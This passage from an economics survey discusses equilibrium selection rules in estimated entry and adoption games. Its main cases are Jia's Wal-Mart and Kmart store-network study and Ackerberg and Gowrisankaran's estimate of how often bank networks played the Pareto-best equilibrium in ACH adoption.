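Here $X_m$ describes the county's size and location, $D_{jm}$ is 1 if the rival chain is in the county, and $N_m$ is the number of small stores. The sum is the chain effect, the benefit of having other stores of the same chain nearby, perhaps from shared deliveries or advertising. It declines with the distance $Z_{ml}$ and stops at 50 miles. The shocks have a variance of one, so the coefficients measure effects in standard deviations of unobserved profit.

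The chain effect links the counties into a single game, in which each chain has more than $10^{600}$ possible networks of stores. The number of stores can also differ between equilibria, so the selection rule determines how many stores open as well as who owns them. In a two-market example from Jia, a chain's only store would lose 0.2 in market A or make 0.1 in market B if it had no rival there. Kmart makes 0.6 less in a market where Wal-Mart also has a store, and Wal-Mart makes 0.7 less where Kmart has one. Wal-Mart also gains 0.3 at each store if it has stores in both markets. In one equilibrium, Kmart has a store in B and Wal-Mart has none, while in the other, Wal-Mart has a store in each market and Kmart has none.

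### How the iteration reaches Kmart's best equilibrium

To solve the game, the economist first needs a way to find one chain's most profitable network when the other's is fixed. If $X_m$ now stands for everything in the profit formula except the chain effect, a profitable network must include county $m$ exactly when

$$X_m + 2\delta\sum_{l\neq m}\frac{D_l}{Z_{ml}} \ge 0.$$

The 2 appears because a new store benefits from each neighbour and each neighbour benefits equally from it. Some networks meet this condition in every county without being the most profitable. Jia therefore uses two passes, like those in the six-firm example, to find the largest and smallest networks that meet it, then compares the profits of all the networks in between. This is feasible because the largest and smallest networks seldom differed over a connected area of more than seven or eight counties.

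The "round robin" iteration then alternates between the chains:

1. Start with no Wal-Mart stores and find Kmart's best network.
2. Find Wal-Mart's best network given Kmart's.
3. Find Kmart's best network given Wal-Mart's, and go back to step 2 until neither network changes.

Each chain's stores make the other's less profitable. After the first round, Kmart's network can therefore only shrink and Wal-Mart's can only grow, so the process must stop. When it does, each network is the best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

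To see that Kmart likes this equilibrium best, call the final networks $K^T$ and $W^T$, and let $K^*$ and $W^*$ be the networks in any other equilibrium. The iteration starts with no Wal-Mart stores, which is no more than $W^*$. Kmart's response is therefore at least as large as $K^*$, and Wal-Mart's response to that is no larger than $W^*$. The same holds in every later round, so $W^T \le W^*$. It follows that

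$$\Pi_K(K^*,W^*) \le \Pi_K(K^*,W^T) \le \Pi_K(K^T,W^T).$$

The first inequality holds because Kmart never loses from facing fewer Wal-Mart stores, and the second because $K^T$ is Kmart's best response to $W^T$. The same argument shows that starting with no Kmart stores gives the equilibrium most profitable for Wal-Mart.

In the two-market example, Kmart first opens in B. Wal-Mart would then lose at least 0.2 whichever stores it opened, so it stays out and the iteration ends. If the iteration starts with no Kmart stores, Wal-Mart opens in both markets and makes 0.5, and Kmart stays out.

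A new Wal-Mart or Kmart drives out some small stores, which helps the other chain. The proof therefore requires that each chain's entry still hurt the other on balance. Jia checked that this holds for both chains at the estimated parameters.

### Estimation and the case for favouring Kmart

Spillovers make the counties' outcomes depend on one another, so the likelihood is no longer a product of one probability per county. Jia used the method of simulated moments instead. A computer draws 150 sets of shocks, solves for the selected equilibrium under each, and averages the results. It then searches for values of the 29 parameters that bring these averages closest to the data on store numbers, on combinations such as "Wal-Mart but no Kmart", on chain stores nearby, and on how all of these vary with market size. The selection rule determines which equilibrium the computer solves for, so a different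 rule can lead to different estimates.

Jia chose a selection rule partly to save computing time. Jia calculated that methods without one would take about a year, because they require estimating the model on perhaps 300 subsamples at more than a day each. The baseline rule favours Kmart because Kmart "derives from an older entity" and might have had a first-mover advantage. The first alternative favours Wal-Mart everywhere, with the hindsight of its later success. The second favours Wal-Mart in the South, where it began, and Kmart elsewhere.

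The historical case for favoring Kmart is weak in these counties. Both chains opened their first store in 1962, although Kmart had the backing of Kresge, an established retailer. Before the 1980s Kmart operated mainly in large metropolitan areas, while Wal-Mart looked for small southern towns with few competitors. The regional rule seems to fit this history better. But Jia solves the game separately for the South and the rest of the country, even though spillovers can cross the boundary between them. The combined store networks may therefore not be an exact equilibrium near that boundary.

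### The estimates and the fit under three rules

The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows measure the remaining gap between model and data, so lower values mean a better fit.

| | Kmart favoured | Wal-Mart favoured | Regional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart, 1988 | −0.33 (0.15) | −0.28 (0.12) | −0.31 (0.20) |
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart, 1997 | −0.74 (0.19) | −0.77 (0.25) | −0.59 (0.14) |
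| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart, 1988 | −1.10 (0.28) | −1.18 (0.29) | −1.13 (0.18) |
| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart, 1997 | −0.68 (0.26) | −0.74 (0.34) | −0.59 (0.16) |
| Kmart's chain effect, 1997 | 0.63 (0.54) | 0.69 (0.53) | 0.85 (0.32) |
| Wal-Mart's chain effect, 1997 | 0.79 (0.36) | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.86 (0.33) |
| Gap between model and data, 1988 | 120.26 | 120.77 | 136.74 |
| Gap between model and data, 1997 | 108.68 | 105.02 | 103.90 |

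Under all three rules, Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart grew between 1988 and 1997 and Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart shrank, which is one of the study's main findings. For a given year, the estimates under different rules mostly differ by less than a standard error. That comparison is rough because all three columns use the same data and the standard errors don't measure the uncertainty in the differences between them.

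Other conclusions are less secure. Jia concludes that economies of scale mattered less for Kmart than for Wal-Mart, but under the regional rule the two chain effects in 1997 are almost equal.

The regional estimate of −0.59 for Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart is also outside the range of the other two, −0.74 to −0.77. At fixed parameters, the Kmart-best and Wal-Mart-best equilibria bound each chain's stores in every other equilibrium, but they don't bound the estimates, because the parameters are re-estimated under each rule. Estimating the model under the two extreme rules therefore doesn't show how far the estimates could move under a rule in between.

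No rule consistently fits best. The regional rule fits best in 1997 but worst, by a wide margin, in 1988, when Wal-Mart's southern advantage was larger. Jia does not formally test these differences, noting that a test would need the statistical distribution of the difference between two measures of fit. Part of the 1988 gap could come from the numerical search for the best parameters.

The choice of demand variable affected the results more than the equilibrium selection rule did. When Jia kept the equilibrium most profitable for Kmart but replaced retail sales with personal income, the gap between model and data rose to 155.65 in 1988 and 216.24 in 1997, and Wal-Mart's estimated effect on Kmart in 1997 became −0.96.

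### Why the rule matters in so few counties

At the baseline estimates, the two extreme equilibria differ on average in 1.41 percent of counties in 1988 (about 29 of 2,065) and 1.58 percent in 1997. With the parameters estimated under the other two rules, the figure is between 1.1 and 2.0 percent. Because the versions of the model make the same prediction in almost every county, very different estimates would be surprising.

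Other simulations in the study help explain why disputed counties are so rare. Leaving the chain effect aside, a county is in dispute only if each chain would make money there alone and neither would if both entered. In the 1988 model, Kmart would open in 474 counties if Wal-Mart were nowhere and in 371 if Wal-Mart were everywhere, so Kmart's entry depends on Wal-Mart's presence in about 103 counties, or 5.0 percent. Wal-Mart would open in 778 counties if Kmart were nowhere and in 400 if Kmart were everywhere, so its entry depends on Kmart's presence in 18.3 percent. If the two kinds of dependence were independent of each other, both would occur in 0.9 percent of counties, close to the 1.1 percent that Jia reports. For 1997, the same calculation gives 1.3 percent, and the reported figure is 1.4.

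The multiplication is the same as in the two-firm example, where 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but the factors are much smaller. Disputes would be more common between rivals that hurt each other more. They might also be more common in big cities, as Jia acknowledges, because the model takes the chains' metropolitan stores as given.

In the lecture slides *Entry in supermarkets and retail*, Schrimpf (2024) takes these percentages as a sign that the equilibrium is usually unique. That is right for a typical county but probably wrong for the whole game. An equilibrium specifies both chains' decisions in all 2,065 counties, so two equilibria that differ in only 29 counties are still different. Since the average difference is 29 counties, nearly every draw of the shocks must have more than one equilibrium.

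A small share of counties can also be a larger share of one chain's stores:

| | Kmart-best equilibrium | Wal-Mart-best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Kmart stores, 1988 | 437 | 413 |
| Wal-Mart stores, 1988 | 651 | 680 |
| Small stores, 1988 | 7,808 | 7,803 |
| Kmart stores, 1997 | 393 | 362 |
| Wal-Mart stores, 1997 | 985 | 1,016 |
| Small stores, 1997 | 6,995 | 6,986 |

Moving from the Kmart-best to the Wal-Mart-best equilibrium reduces Kmart's store count by 5 percent in 1988 and 8 percent in 1997. The total number of chain stores rises by only five in 1988 and doesn't change in 1997. The selection rule therefore matters for predicting Kmart's network, but very little for predicting the total number of chain stores or outcomes for small retailers.

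### Policy predictions under each rule

Jia simulated changes in market conditions under both extreme equilibria. If Kmart's profits rose by as much as a 10 percent larger population in every county would raise them, Kmart would add 45 stores in 1988 in either equilibrium. In 1997 it would add 52 in the equilibrium best for Kmart and 49 in the one best for Wal-Mart. With the same change to its own profits, Wal-Mart would add 56 stores in 1988 in either equilibrium, and 73 or 70 in 1997, depending on the equilibrium. The two equilibria thus give much closer predictions for changes in the number of stores than for the number itself, as long as the same selection rule applies before and after.

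Both sets of predictions use the parameters estimated under the Kmart rule, so they don't show what an economist would predict using the Wal-Mart rule for both estimation and prediction. Jia says the results from the other specifications are similar but does not print them.

Some of the study's predictions take the chains' locations as given, so they need no selection rule once the parameters are known. With neither chain present in 1988, the model predicts 9,261 small stores in these counties. With a Kmart in every county and no Wal-Mart, it predicts 7,057, more than a third of which would not earn back their original cost of entry. Kmart's arrival thus makes entry a losing investment for about half of the original 9,261 stores, and the figure for Wal-Mart is similar.

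The rule applies when both chains can respond. To measure the effect of Wal-Mart's expansion, Jia gave Wal-Mart its 1997 profits while keeping everyone else's at 1988 levels. The number of small stores fell by 380, or 55 percent of the actual decline of 693. When Jia instead started from 1997 and returned Wal-Mart to its 1988 profits, the estimated effect was 259 stores, or 37 percent of the decline. The choice of equilibrium probably matters much less here than the choice of base year, since small-store totals differ by fewer than ten between the two extreme equilibria.

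The study also simulates a subsidy to Wal-Mart stores equal to 10 percent of their average profit, or roughly $1 million per store over its lifetime. This raises the number of Wal-Marts per county from 0.32 to 0.34 in 1988. At 300 employees per store, Wal-Mart adds about seven jobs per county, while other stores lose one. A subsidy that doubled small stores' profits would add 13 jobs per county. Jia concludes that direct subsidies are not an effective way to create jobs in this industry.

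Even without a subsidy, the equilibrium most profitable for Wal-Mart has 29 more Wal-Marts than the one most profitable for Kmart, a difference of about four Wal-Mart jobs per county. An economist who used different selection rules to predict outcomes before and after a subsidy could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the subsidy.

### Is the favoured firm the same as a first mover?

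With two firms and one market, choosing the equilibrium most profitable for firm 1 gives the same outcome as letting firm 1 decide first and firm 2 observe its decision. Where there are multiple equilibria, firm 1 enters and firm 2 stays out, which is the equilibrium firm 1 prefers. Elsewhere, the order of moves makes no difference, because firm 1 could deter firm 2 only by entering, and if it loses money as the sole entrant, it has no other market in which to recover the loss.

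With several markets, a first mover can accept a loss in one to protect its profit in another. Suppose we change the numbers in the two-market example so that Kmart loses 0.2 in market A and makes 0.5 in market B, less 0.6 in any market where Wal-Mart also has a store. Wal-Mart makes 0.1 in each market, plus 0.4 per store if it has stores in both, less 0.7 in any market where Kmart also has a store.

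| Kmart's stores | Wal-Mart's best response | Kmart's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0 |
| A only | A and B | −0.8 |
| B only | A and B | −0.1 |
| A and B | None | 0.3 |

If the chains move at the same time, Kmart will not open in market A, where it loses money whatever Wal-Mart does. Wal-Mart then does best by opening in both markets, and Kmart stays out of B too. This is the only equilibrium, so Kmart opens no stores even under the rule that selects its most profitable equilibrium.

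If Kmart moves first and can commit, it opens in both markets. The store in A breaks up Wal-Mart's network, so Wal-Mart stays out and Kmart makes 0.3. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because if Wal-Mart stays out, Kmart would want to close its store in A.

A firm that moves first earns at least as much as it would in its most profitable simultaneous-move equilibrium. It can choose its network from that equilibrium, and if the rival has only one best response, the rival will choose its network from the same equilibrium. Kmart's profit in its most profitable equilibrium is therefore a lower bound on what it would earn as a first mover, but the stores might be in different places if Kmart moved first.

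This weakens the first-mover argument for the baseline rule. Jia says the model leaves out pre-emption, and cites long leases and heavy investment to justify assuming that the chains keep their locations however small stores react. The same leases could have let one chain pre-empt the other. If Kmart did move first, the right model has the chains moving in sequence, and its outcome may not be an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, in which case no selection rule could choose it.

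### Order-of-entry rules in other studies

Order-of-entry assumptions are more common in models that treat each market separately. Berry used them to predict which airlines would serve a route, as well as how many. Suppose a route has room for $N$ firms. Any firm that would be profitable even with $N+1$ firms on the route is certain to enter, and the remaining places go to the earliest movers among the firms that would be profitable with $N$.

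Berry estimated the model under two orders of entry. In one, the most profitable firms move first. In the other, airlines already on the route move first, with the more profitable ones ahead within each group. In this model the order affects only which firms enter, yet the estimates differed greatly. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of firms, which measures how much competition reduces profit, was 0.527 when the most profitable firms moved first and 4.90 when incumbents did. The estimated effect of distance changed sign, from 1.72 to −1.45 per thousand miles.

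These differences matter for policy. On a 1,000-mile route, the estimates imply room for 11 airlines that serve both cities but have almost no share of their traffic if the most profitable firms move first, but only one if incumbents do. Both figures leave out population and unobserved profit. Berry's published simulation uses the incumbents-first estimates and predicts that giving every airline access to both airports would raise the average number of airlines per route from 1.70 to 2.08. The estimates with the most profitable firms first would presumably imply a much larger increase.

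The incumbents-first version fitted better (26.2 against 33.3), but neither version is rejected by the usual standards. Berry preferred the incumbents-first version partly because incumbents may control access to airports, and described the statistical grounds for it as somewhat weak.

Mazzeo (2002), in *Product choice and oligopoly market structure*, examined an order-of-entry assumption in a different setting, 492 small motel markets along US interstate highways. Each motel chooses whether to enter and whether to offer low or high quality. In one version of the game, motels make both choices in sequence and cannot change them. In the other, they first decide whether to enter and then choose their qualities simultaneously. (Peter Reiss had outlined the general approach to estimating such games in a 1996 review.)

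The two versions can predict different mixes of motels. Suppose a town has one high-quality motel, and a second owner would earn more by opening a low-quality one if nobody followed. But a third owner could then profitably open another high-quality motel, which would make the low-quality one unprofitable. In the sequential version, the second owner anticipates this and chooses high quality, so the town has two high-quality motels. In the other version, the number of motels is fixed at two before the owners choose quality, so the town gets one of each. Mazzeo found that the version used made little difference to the estimates, although it changed the predicted mix in some cases.

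All of these studies assume an order. Yoon (2020), in *Identification of Sequential Games*, instead assumes that the firms know the order but the economist does not. Yoon shows how to identify the order separately from the selection rule when firms also have private information.

### When is agreement across rules reassuring?

The airline results show that different selection rules can lead to very different estimates, so agreement is worth reporting. Agreement is strong evidence of robustness if disputed markets are common at the estimates, because other features of the data must then be determining profits. When disputed markets are rare, the rules make nearly the same predictions, so the estimates would agree almost automatically.

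The estimates in the Kmart and Wal-Mart study imply few disputed counties, so predictions for similar counties under similar conditions hardly depend on the selection rule. But the agreement between the estimates doesn't show that Kmart was the favoured firm, because rules that differ in about 30 counties are hard to tell apart. It also doesn't show that disputes were rare in reality, since a model with stronger competition, more disputed counties and a different selection rule might fit the same data. The three sets of estimates are some evidence against this possibility, because each came from a separate search and all three implied few disputes. However, Jia did not try a rule that randomises or one that depends on local conditions.

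A policy could also make disputes more common than they were in the data, for example by making a weaker chain as profitable as its rival. So it would help if economists reported the share of disputed markets in the estimated model before and after the simulated policy.

### Later uses of the method

Nishida (2009), in *Estimating a Model of Strategic Network Choice*, extended the approach to chains that can open several stores in the same market. Nishida studied two convenience-store chains, Family Mart and LAWSON, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, which was divided into 834 inhabited squares of one square kilometre. Family Mart had 142 stores in these squares and LAWSON had 102, with up to seven from one chain in a single square. Because the model allows several stores per square, a chain's own stores can take customers from one another while still saving on deliveries. Nishida also used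 revenue data to measure costs and profits in money, which was not possible in the American study.

Nishida simulates a merger and predicts that the combined chain would have more stores in the city centre and fewer in the suburbs. The merger leaves no rival chain in the model, so the new network is found by maximising one firm's profit, and the selection rule affects the prediction only through the estimates. Nishida also predicts that ending a zoning restriction would increase each chain's number of stores in the restricted areas by about 40 percent. Both chains would still compete in that case, so if the game had several equilibria, the prediction would depend directly on the rule.

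The method works for only two rival chains, because the sign reversal behind it fails with three. Ellickson (2009), in a discussion of Nishida's paper, describes the alternative as working with inequalities instead of solving the whole game. Ellickson, Houghton and Timmins used this approach for discount retailing in *Estimating Network Economies in Retail Chains*, which allowed them to include any number of rivals. They found that Kmart and Target gained most from having their own stores nearby, whereas Jia had found a larger benefit for Wal-Mart than for Kmart. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to the selection rule, but Kmart's benefit was already level with Wal-Mart's in the regional-rule estimates for 1997.

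## How is the probability of the Pareto-best equilibrium estimated?

Under best-worst randomisation, the economist estimates how often markets are in the Pareto-best equilibrium rather than the Pareto-worst one, instead of choosing the equilibrium before estimating profits, as Jia did. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran used this rule to study why American banks and their customers made so little use of an electronic payment system, and whether some towns were stuck in an equilibrium with too little adoption. Their 2003 working paper and the 2006 version in the RAND Journal of Economics use different models and reach different conclusions about subsidies. The estimates and simulation results below come from the working paper.

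### Banks and customers in 456 networks

The Federal Reserve developed the automated clearing house (ACH) as an electronic alternative to the paper cheque. It is typically used to pay wages and household bills. An ACH payment can go through only if both the sending and receiving banks have adopted the system. The Federal Reserve's billing records show how many ACH payments each bank originated in each of 11 quarters, from the second quarter of 1995 to the end of 1997.

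Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran put banks in the same network if their headquarters were within 30 kilometres of each other, directly or through a chain of other banks. They kept networks with ten banks or fewer that did nearly all their business locally. This left 456 networks, mostly around small, isolated towns, with 878 local banks and 661 branches of banks based elsewhere. In 56 percent of the observations, the network had only one local bank.

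The game has two stages. Local banks first decide simultaneously whether to adopt ACH. Customers of the adopting banks then decide whether to use it, which has a fixed cost for them too. Let $u_t$ be the share of the network's customers who adopt in quarter $t$, weighted by how many payments they make. A customer of an adopting bank $j$ adopts with probability

$$P_{jt} = \Lambda\big(\beta_0 + (\beta_1+\beta_2 p_t)\,u_t + \beta_3 t + \alpha_{jt}\big), \qquad \Lambda(z)=\frac{e^z}{1+e^z},$$

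where $p_t$ is the Federal Reserve's fee and $\alpha_{jt}$ stands for differences that the economist does not observe. If the bank's customers make $T_{jt}$ payments in total, $T_{jt}P_{jt}u_t$ of them go through ACH, because both the payer and the recipient must have adopted. The bank adopts if its extra margin on these payments covers its own fixed cost. The model takes the decisions of outside banks as given, since their head offices probably make them for a whole region or the whole country.

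When one bank adopts, other banks' customers can pay more people electronically, so adoption decisions are complements. The model also holds each bank's deposits fixed, so a bank that stays out loses no customers to one that adopts. The greatest equilibrium is therefore Pareto-best and the least is Pareto-worst, for customers as well as for banks. The two passes described earlier find both, and a computer could solve for about 100,000 equilibria in three seconds.

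### The rule and the likelihood

Each network $m$ draws a number $\nu_m$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, once for all 11 quarters. It is in the Pareto-best equilibrium if

$$\nu_m < q, \qquad q = \frac{e^{w}}{1+e^{w}},$$

and in the Pareto-worst equilibrium otherwise. The economist estimates $w$, which can be any number, and the formula keeps $q$ between 0 and 1. A value of $w=0$ means that half the networks are in each equilibrium.

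The rule extends an approach from *The Effect Of Statistical Discrimination On Black-White Wage Inequality* (Moro, 2003), which estimated a labour market model together with the equilibrium being played. Moro had a single national market in each year and so estimated the equilibrium itself. With hundreds of separate networks, one can instead estimate how often the Pareto-best equilibrium is played. Moro found that a change of equilibrium could not explain the decline in American wage inequality.

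The economist does not see which equilibrium a network is in, so its likelihood is a weighted average:

$$L_m = q\,L_m^{\text{best}} + (1-q)\,L_m^{\text{worst}}.$$

To compute $L_m^{\text{best}}$, the computer draws a set of shocks for the network, solves for the Pareto-best equilibrium in every quarter, and calculates the probability of the recorded payments given the simulated ones. It multiplies these probabilities across all banks and quarters, then averages the products over many sets of shocks. $L_m^{\text{worst}}$ is computed the same way from the Pareto-worst equilibrium. The weighting by $q$ comes after the multiplication over quarters, so a network cannot be in the best equilibrium in one quarter and the worst in the next.

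A simulated number of payments would almost never equal the recorded number, so the model needs measurement error to avoid a likelihood of zero. Many banks recorded fewer than ten payments in a quarter, perhaps as a favour to one customer. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran therefore assumed that a non-adopter records some payments 20 percent of the time and that an adopter records no payments 5 percent of the time. They chose the first figure after inspecting the data and called the second more arbitrary.

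Suppose a network's record is three times as probable under the best equilibrium as under the worst, and $q$ is 0.39. The probability that this network is in the best equilibrium is then

$$\frac{0.39\times 3}{0.39\times 3+0.61\times 1} \approx 0.66.$$

A sample with many such networks would push the estimate of $q$ upwards. If the two equilibria are the same in a network, then $L_m^{\text{best}}$ equals $L_m^{\text{worst}}$, so $q$ drops out of the formula and the network provides no information about $q$.

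### What could reveal the probability

Data from one kind of market may not be enough to estimate $q$. de Paula discusses an example that Boyan Jovanovic published in 1989. Put in terms of entry costs, the example has two firms that each earn $\theta$ before costs if both enter and nothing if only one does. Their costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It is always an equilibrium for neither firm to enter, and it is also an equilibrium for both to enter if both costs are below $\theta$. The probability that both enter is therefore $q\theta^2$. If both enter in 16 percent of markets, $\theta$ could be 0.4 with the best equilibrium always played, or 0.8 with the best equilibrium played a quarter of the time. If a policy raised $\theta$ by 0.1, the share of markets with both firms would rise to 25 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

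The ACH study compares networks with different numbers of banks. A bank alone in its network has no local rival to coordinate with, so a second equilibrium is unlikely or impossible. With more banks, the best and worst equilibria are more likely to differ. If networks with several banks vary more than their observed features can explain, and networks with one bank do not, the extra variation is evidence that some of the larger networks are in the best equilibrium and others in the worst.

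Unobserved differences between towns can produce the same pattern. Suppose each of two banks earns 0.3 from adopting alone and 0.7 if both adopt, as the restaurants did earlier. In one world, adoption costs 0.6 everywhere, and half the towns are in each equilibrium. In another, it costs 0.2 in half the towns and 0.8 in the rest. In both worlds, both banks adopt in half the towns and neither does in the other half. The reason matters for policy because a temporary subsidy might move a town in the first world to the better equilibrium permanently, whereas in the second world any adoption it caused would end when the subsidy did.

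Data from towns with one bank can distinguish these two worlds. If a lone adopter still earns 0.3, no bank in these towns adopts in the first world, and half of them do in the second. This test works only if unobserved costs vary as much among one-bank towns as among larger ones. If they vary more among larger towns, the method will wrongly count the extra variation as evidence of multiple equilibria.

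The ACH model allows for unobserved differences through the term $\alpha_{jt}$, which includes a permanent effect for each bank and another for each network. The network effect is especially hard to tell apart from the choice of equilibrium, because both are the same for all banks in a network and last for all 11 quarters. One-bank networks don't help separate the network effect from the bank effect, because only the sum of the two matters there. The estimates of both the size of the network effect and $q$ therefore have to come from the networks with several banks.

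An earlier study of ACH shows why clustering is doubtful evidence. In *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, Gowrisankaran and Stavins (2002) looked for network effects in three ways: whether adoption was clustered, whether banks adopted more often in concentrated markets or beside larger competitors, and whether local banks responded to adoption by small branches of large outside banks. To avoid using clustering to estimate the strength of network effects, the main specification in Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran allows for shocks that hit a whole network in a given quarter. But the estimate of $q$ still depends on unexplained similarity within networks, which is a form of clustering.

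Other assumptions make it possible to separate the two explanations. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2013), in *Identification of Games of Incomplete Information with Multiple Equilibria*, study games in which players have private information and the differences hidden from the economist take a limited number of values. One of their examples is a school class, where pupils may work harder because the teacher is better or because each expects the others to work hard. The method first finds the distinct patterns of behaviour in the data and then works out the payoffs behind them. If two patterns imply the same payoffs, they must be different equilibria of one game. The method requires more than two players, among other conditions. In the ACH model, by contrast, banks know one another's costs and the hidden differences vary continuously.

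### An estimate of 39 percent

The 2003 estimate of $w$ is −0.461, with a standard error of 0.024. This puts about 39 percent of networks in the Pareto-best equilibrium and 61 percent in the Pareto-worst. By itself, the result suggests that most towns were stuck in a bad equilibrium. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran then forced every network into one equilibrium or the other, and the predictions barely changed:

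| 2003 version | Banks adopting | Customers adopting | Payments through ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mixture | 79.4% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| All networks in the worst equilibrium | 79.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| All networks in the best equilibrium | 79.5% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| No average fixed cost for banks | 96.5% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| No average fixed cost for customers | 98.2% | 54.5% | 33.1% |

The difference in bank adoption is 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 878 local banks. Simulation error may be nearly as large, since customer adoption is 24.5 percent in both equilibria but 24.6 percent under the mixture, where it should lie between the two. So a bad choice of equilibrium does not explain why people made so few payments through ACH. According to the model, the main obstacle was the fixed cost to customers.

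The other estimates help explain why the equilibria are so close. The coefficient $\beta_1$, which measures how much customers respond to one another, is 0.556, and the fee reduces the response further. Leaving aside the fee, the time trend and unobserved differences, a customer adopts with probability 10 percent if nobody else does and 17 percent if everybody else does. If another 10 percent of customers adopt, a customer's probability of adopting rises by at most 1.4 percentage points. That response is too weak for customers to have two equilibria once the banks have decided.

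Any second equilibrium must therefore involve the banks' decisions, and such equilibria are also rare at the estimated parameters. Two banks in the same network would usually both have to be close to indifferent, with each adopting only if the other did. But the average fixed cost for banks is low relative to their margin, so most banks with many interested customers adopt whatever the other banks do. Removing that cost in the model raises the share of banks adopting by 17 percentage points but doesn't change the share of payments made through ACH, so the banks that had stayed out evidently had very few customers who wanted the service.

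### Can the estimate be that precise?

If the two equilibria nearly coincide, the data should contain little information about how often each is played. Yet the standard error of 0.024 implies that the 95 percent confidence interval for $q$ runs only from 38 to 40 percent.

We can check this against the best possible case. Suppose the economist could see which equilibrium each of the 456 networks was in and only had to count. The standard error of $w$ would then be

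$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{456\times 0.39\times 0.61}} \approx 0.096,$$

which is four times the reported figure. To get a standard error of 0.024 by direct counting would take about 7,200 networks. If only the 190 or so networks with several banks are informative, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.15.

A network is informative about $q$ only if its two equilibria differ. A difference of two banks in a typical quarter means that at most about two networks are informative. Even if these were different networks in each of the 11 quarters, there would be only about 22 in total. The standard error would then be at least 0.44, and the confidence interval would run from about 21 to 60 percent. This calculation is rough because the published adoption rates are rounded, but any reasonable version of it seems very unlikely to give 0.024.

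Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran calculated their standard errors with a bootstrap. They resampled networks from the original sample 50 times, re-estimated the model on each new sample, and measured how much the estimates varied. This normally works well, but it can fail if the likelihood is almost flat in $w$. A numerical search that starts near −0.461 may then stop near −0.461 in every sample, and the estimate will look stable even though the data barely constrain it. This explanation is possible but not established. Another is that the assumed distributions of shocks and measurement error determine the estimate, in which case a small change in those assumptions could change it substantially.

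The paper also marks $w$ as statistically significant at the 1 percent level, which here means only that the data reject an equal split between the two equilibria. The result doesn't test whether both occur, because if only one did, $w$ would be plus or minus infinity.

The model's fit is another reason to doubt the estimate of $q$. The correlation between adoption decisions of banks in the same network and quarter is 0.08 in the data but 0.30 in the model. The estimate of $q$ is supposed to come from similarity within networks that the rest of the model cannot explain, but the fitted model produces more similarity than there is in the data.

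An imprecise estimate of $q$ does not necessarily make the other estimates unreliable. Hahn and Moon (2010), in *Panel Data Models with Finite Number of Multiple Equilibria*, examine a simple entry game played repeatedly in many markets. They note that when two equilibria are very similar, an economist can easily assign a market to the wrong one, but the mistake should have little effect on estimated profits because both equilibria imply nearly the same behaviour. They have not yet made this intuition rigorous, though their simulations support it. By the same reasoning, the ACH study's conclusions about customers' costs are probably more reliable than its figure of 39 percent.

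### The subsidy simulations

Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran used the 2003 estimates to simulate subsidies for customers and banks. The last two columns of the table show bank profits and customer utility after subtracting the cost of the subsidy, on a scale where the outcome without a subsidy is 100. The baseline differs slightly from the one in the previous table.

| 2003 version | Banks adopting | Customers adopting | Payments through ACH | Net bank profits | Net customer utility |
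|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 79.6% | 23.6% | 7.7% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% of customers' average fixed cost | 87.5% | 30.4% | 11.8% | 155 | 100 |
| All of customers' average fixed cost | 97.9% | 53.7% | 32.1% | 423 | 70 |
| All of banks' average fixed cost | 96.4% | 23.7% | 7.7% | 100 | 103 |

The model measures profits and utility in different units with no exchange rate between them, so a policy clearly raises welfare only if neither falls. The 25 percent customer subsidy meets this test because it leaves net utility unchanged and raises bank profits by more than half. Paying all of the customers' average cost raises profits much more but reduces net utility, because some customers then adopt even though the benefit is smaller than the cost. The bank subsidy slightly raises utility and slightly lowers profits net of its cost, so its effect on welfare is ambiguous. Even a bank subsidy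 large enough to make every local bank adopt leaves ACH's share of payments at 7.7 percent.

These results do not depend on a move from the worst equilibrium to the best. Adoption is too low in both, because customers ignore the benefit that their adoption gives to others. If customers maximised their joint utility, 9.6 percent of payments would go through ACH instead of 8.3 percent, an increase of about 16 percent. If the local banks maximised their joint profits, the share would stay at 8.3 percent.

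The selection rule therefore hardly matters for the prediction without a subsidy. It probably matters little under the subsidies too, because customers' responses to one another remain weak, but the simulations do not compare the two equilibria in that case. A subsidy that made many more banks nearly indifferent could widen the gap between the two equilibria.

### The 2006 version

In the 2003 version, both people in a transaction must have paid the fixed cost of adoption. In the published 2006 article, Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran distinguish two types of payment. Two-way payments still require both customers to adopt, but one-way payments require nothing of the recipient. Direct deposit of wages is close to a one-way payment, since the employer has to update its payroll system and the employee has very little to do. The customers in the model now explicitly include employers, utilities and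 small businesses.

The 2003 version used simulated maximum likelihood, partly because matching selected features of the data would have required a long list of correlations across banks and quarters. The 2006 version instead used indirect inference, a variant of the method of simulated moments, which Jia used. The selection rule enters through the simulated data, where some networks are in the best equilibrium and others in the worst.

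The later version still finds that customers' fixed costs are the main obstacle, but it is much more favourable to bank subsidies. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran (2006) conclude that "moderate subsidies to customers and larger subsidies to banks" could raise welfare significantly. One-way payments are a likely reason for the change. Suppose every bank has adopted but only a quarter of customers have. Then one sixteenth of payments go through ACH if all are two-way, and a quarter do if all are one-way. With one-way payments, a bank that adopts makes all its customers reachable at once, including those who take no action, so its decision is worth much more to other banks' customers.

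For the same reason, the two equilibria may be further apart in the 2006 model. Stronger effects between banks make it easier for a network to have an equilibrium in which no bank adopts because the others have not. The 39 percent estimate and the near-identical adoption rates come from the 2003 model and should not be attributed to the published article.

### Intermediate equilibria, time and market traits

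Best-worst randomisation gives no weight to equilibria between the two extremes. For any selection rule, however, some value of $q$ reproduces average adoption, because that average lies between its values at the two extremes.

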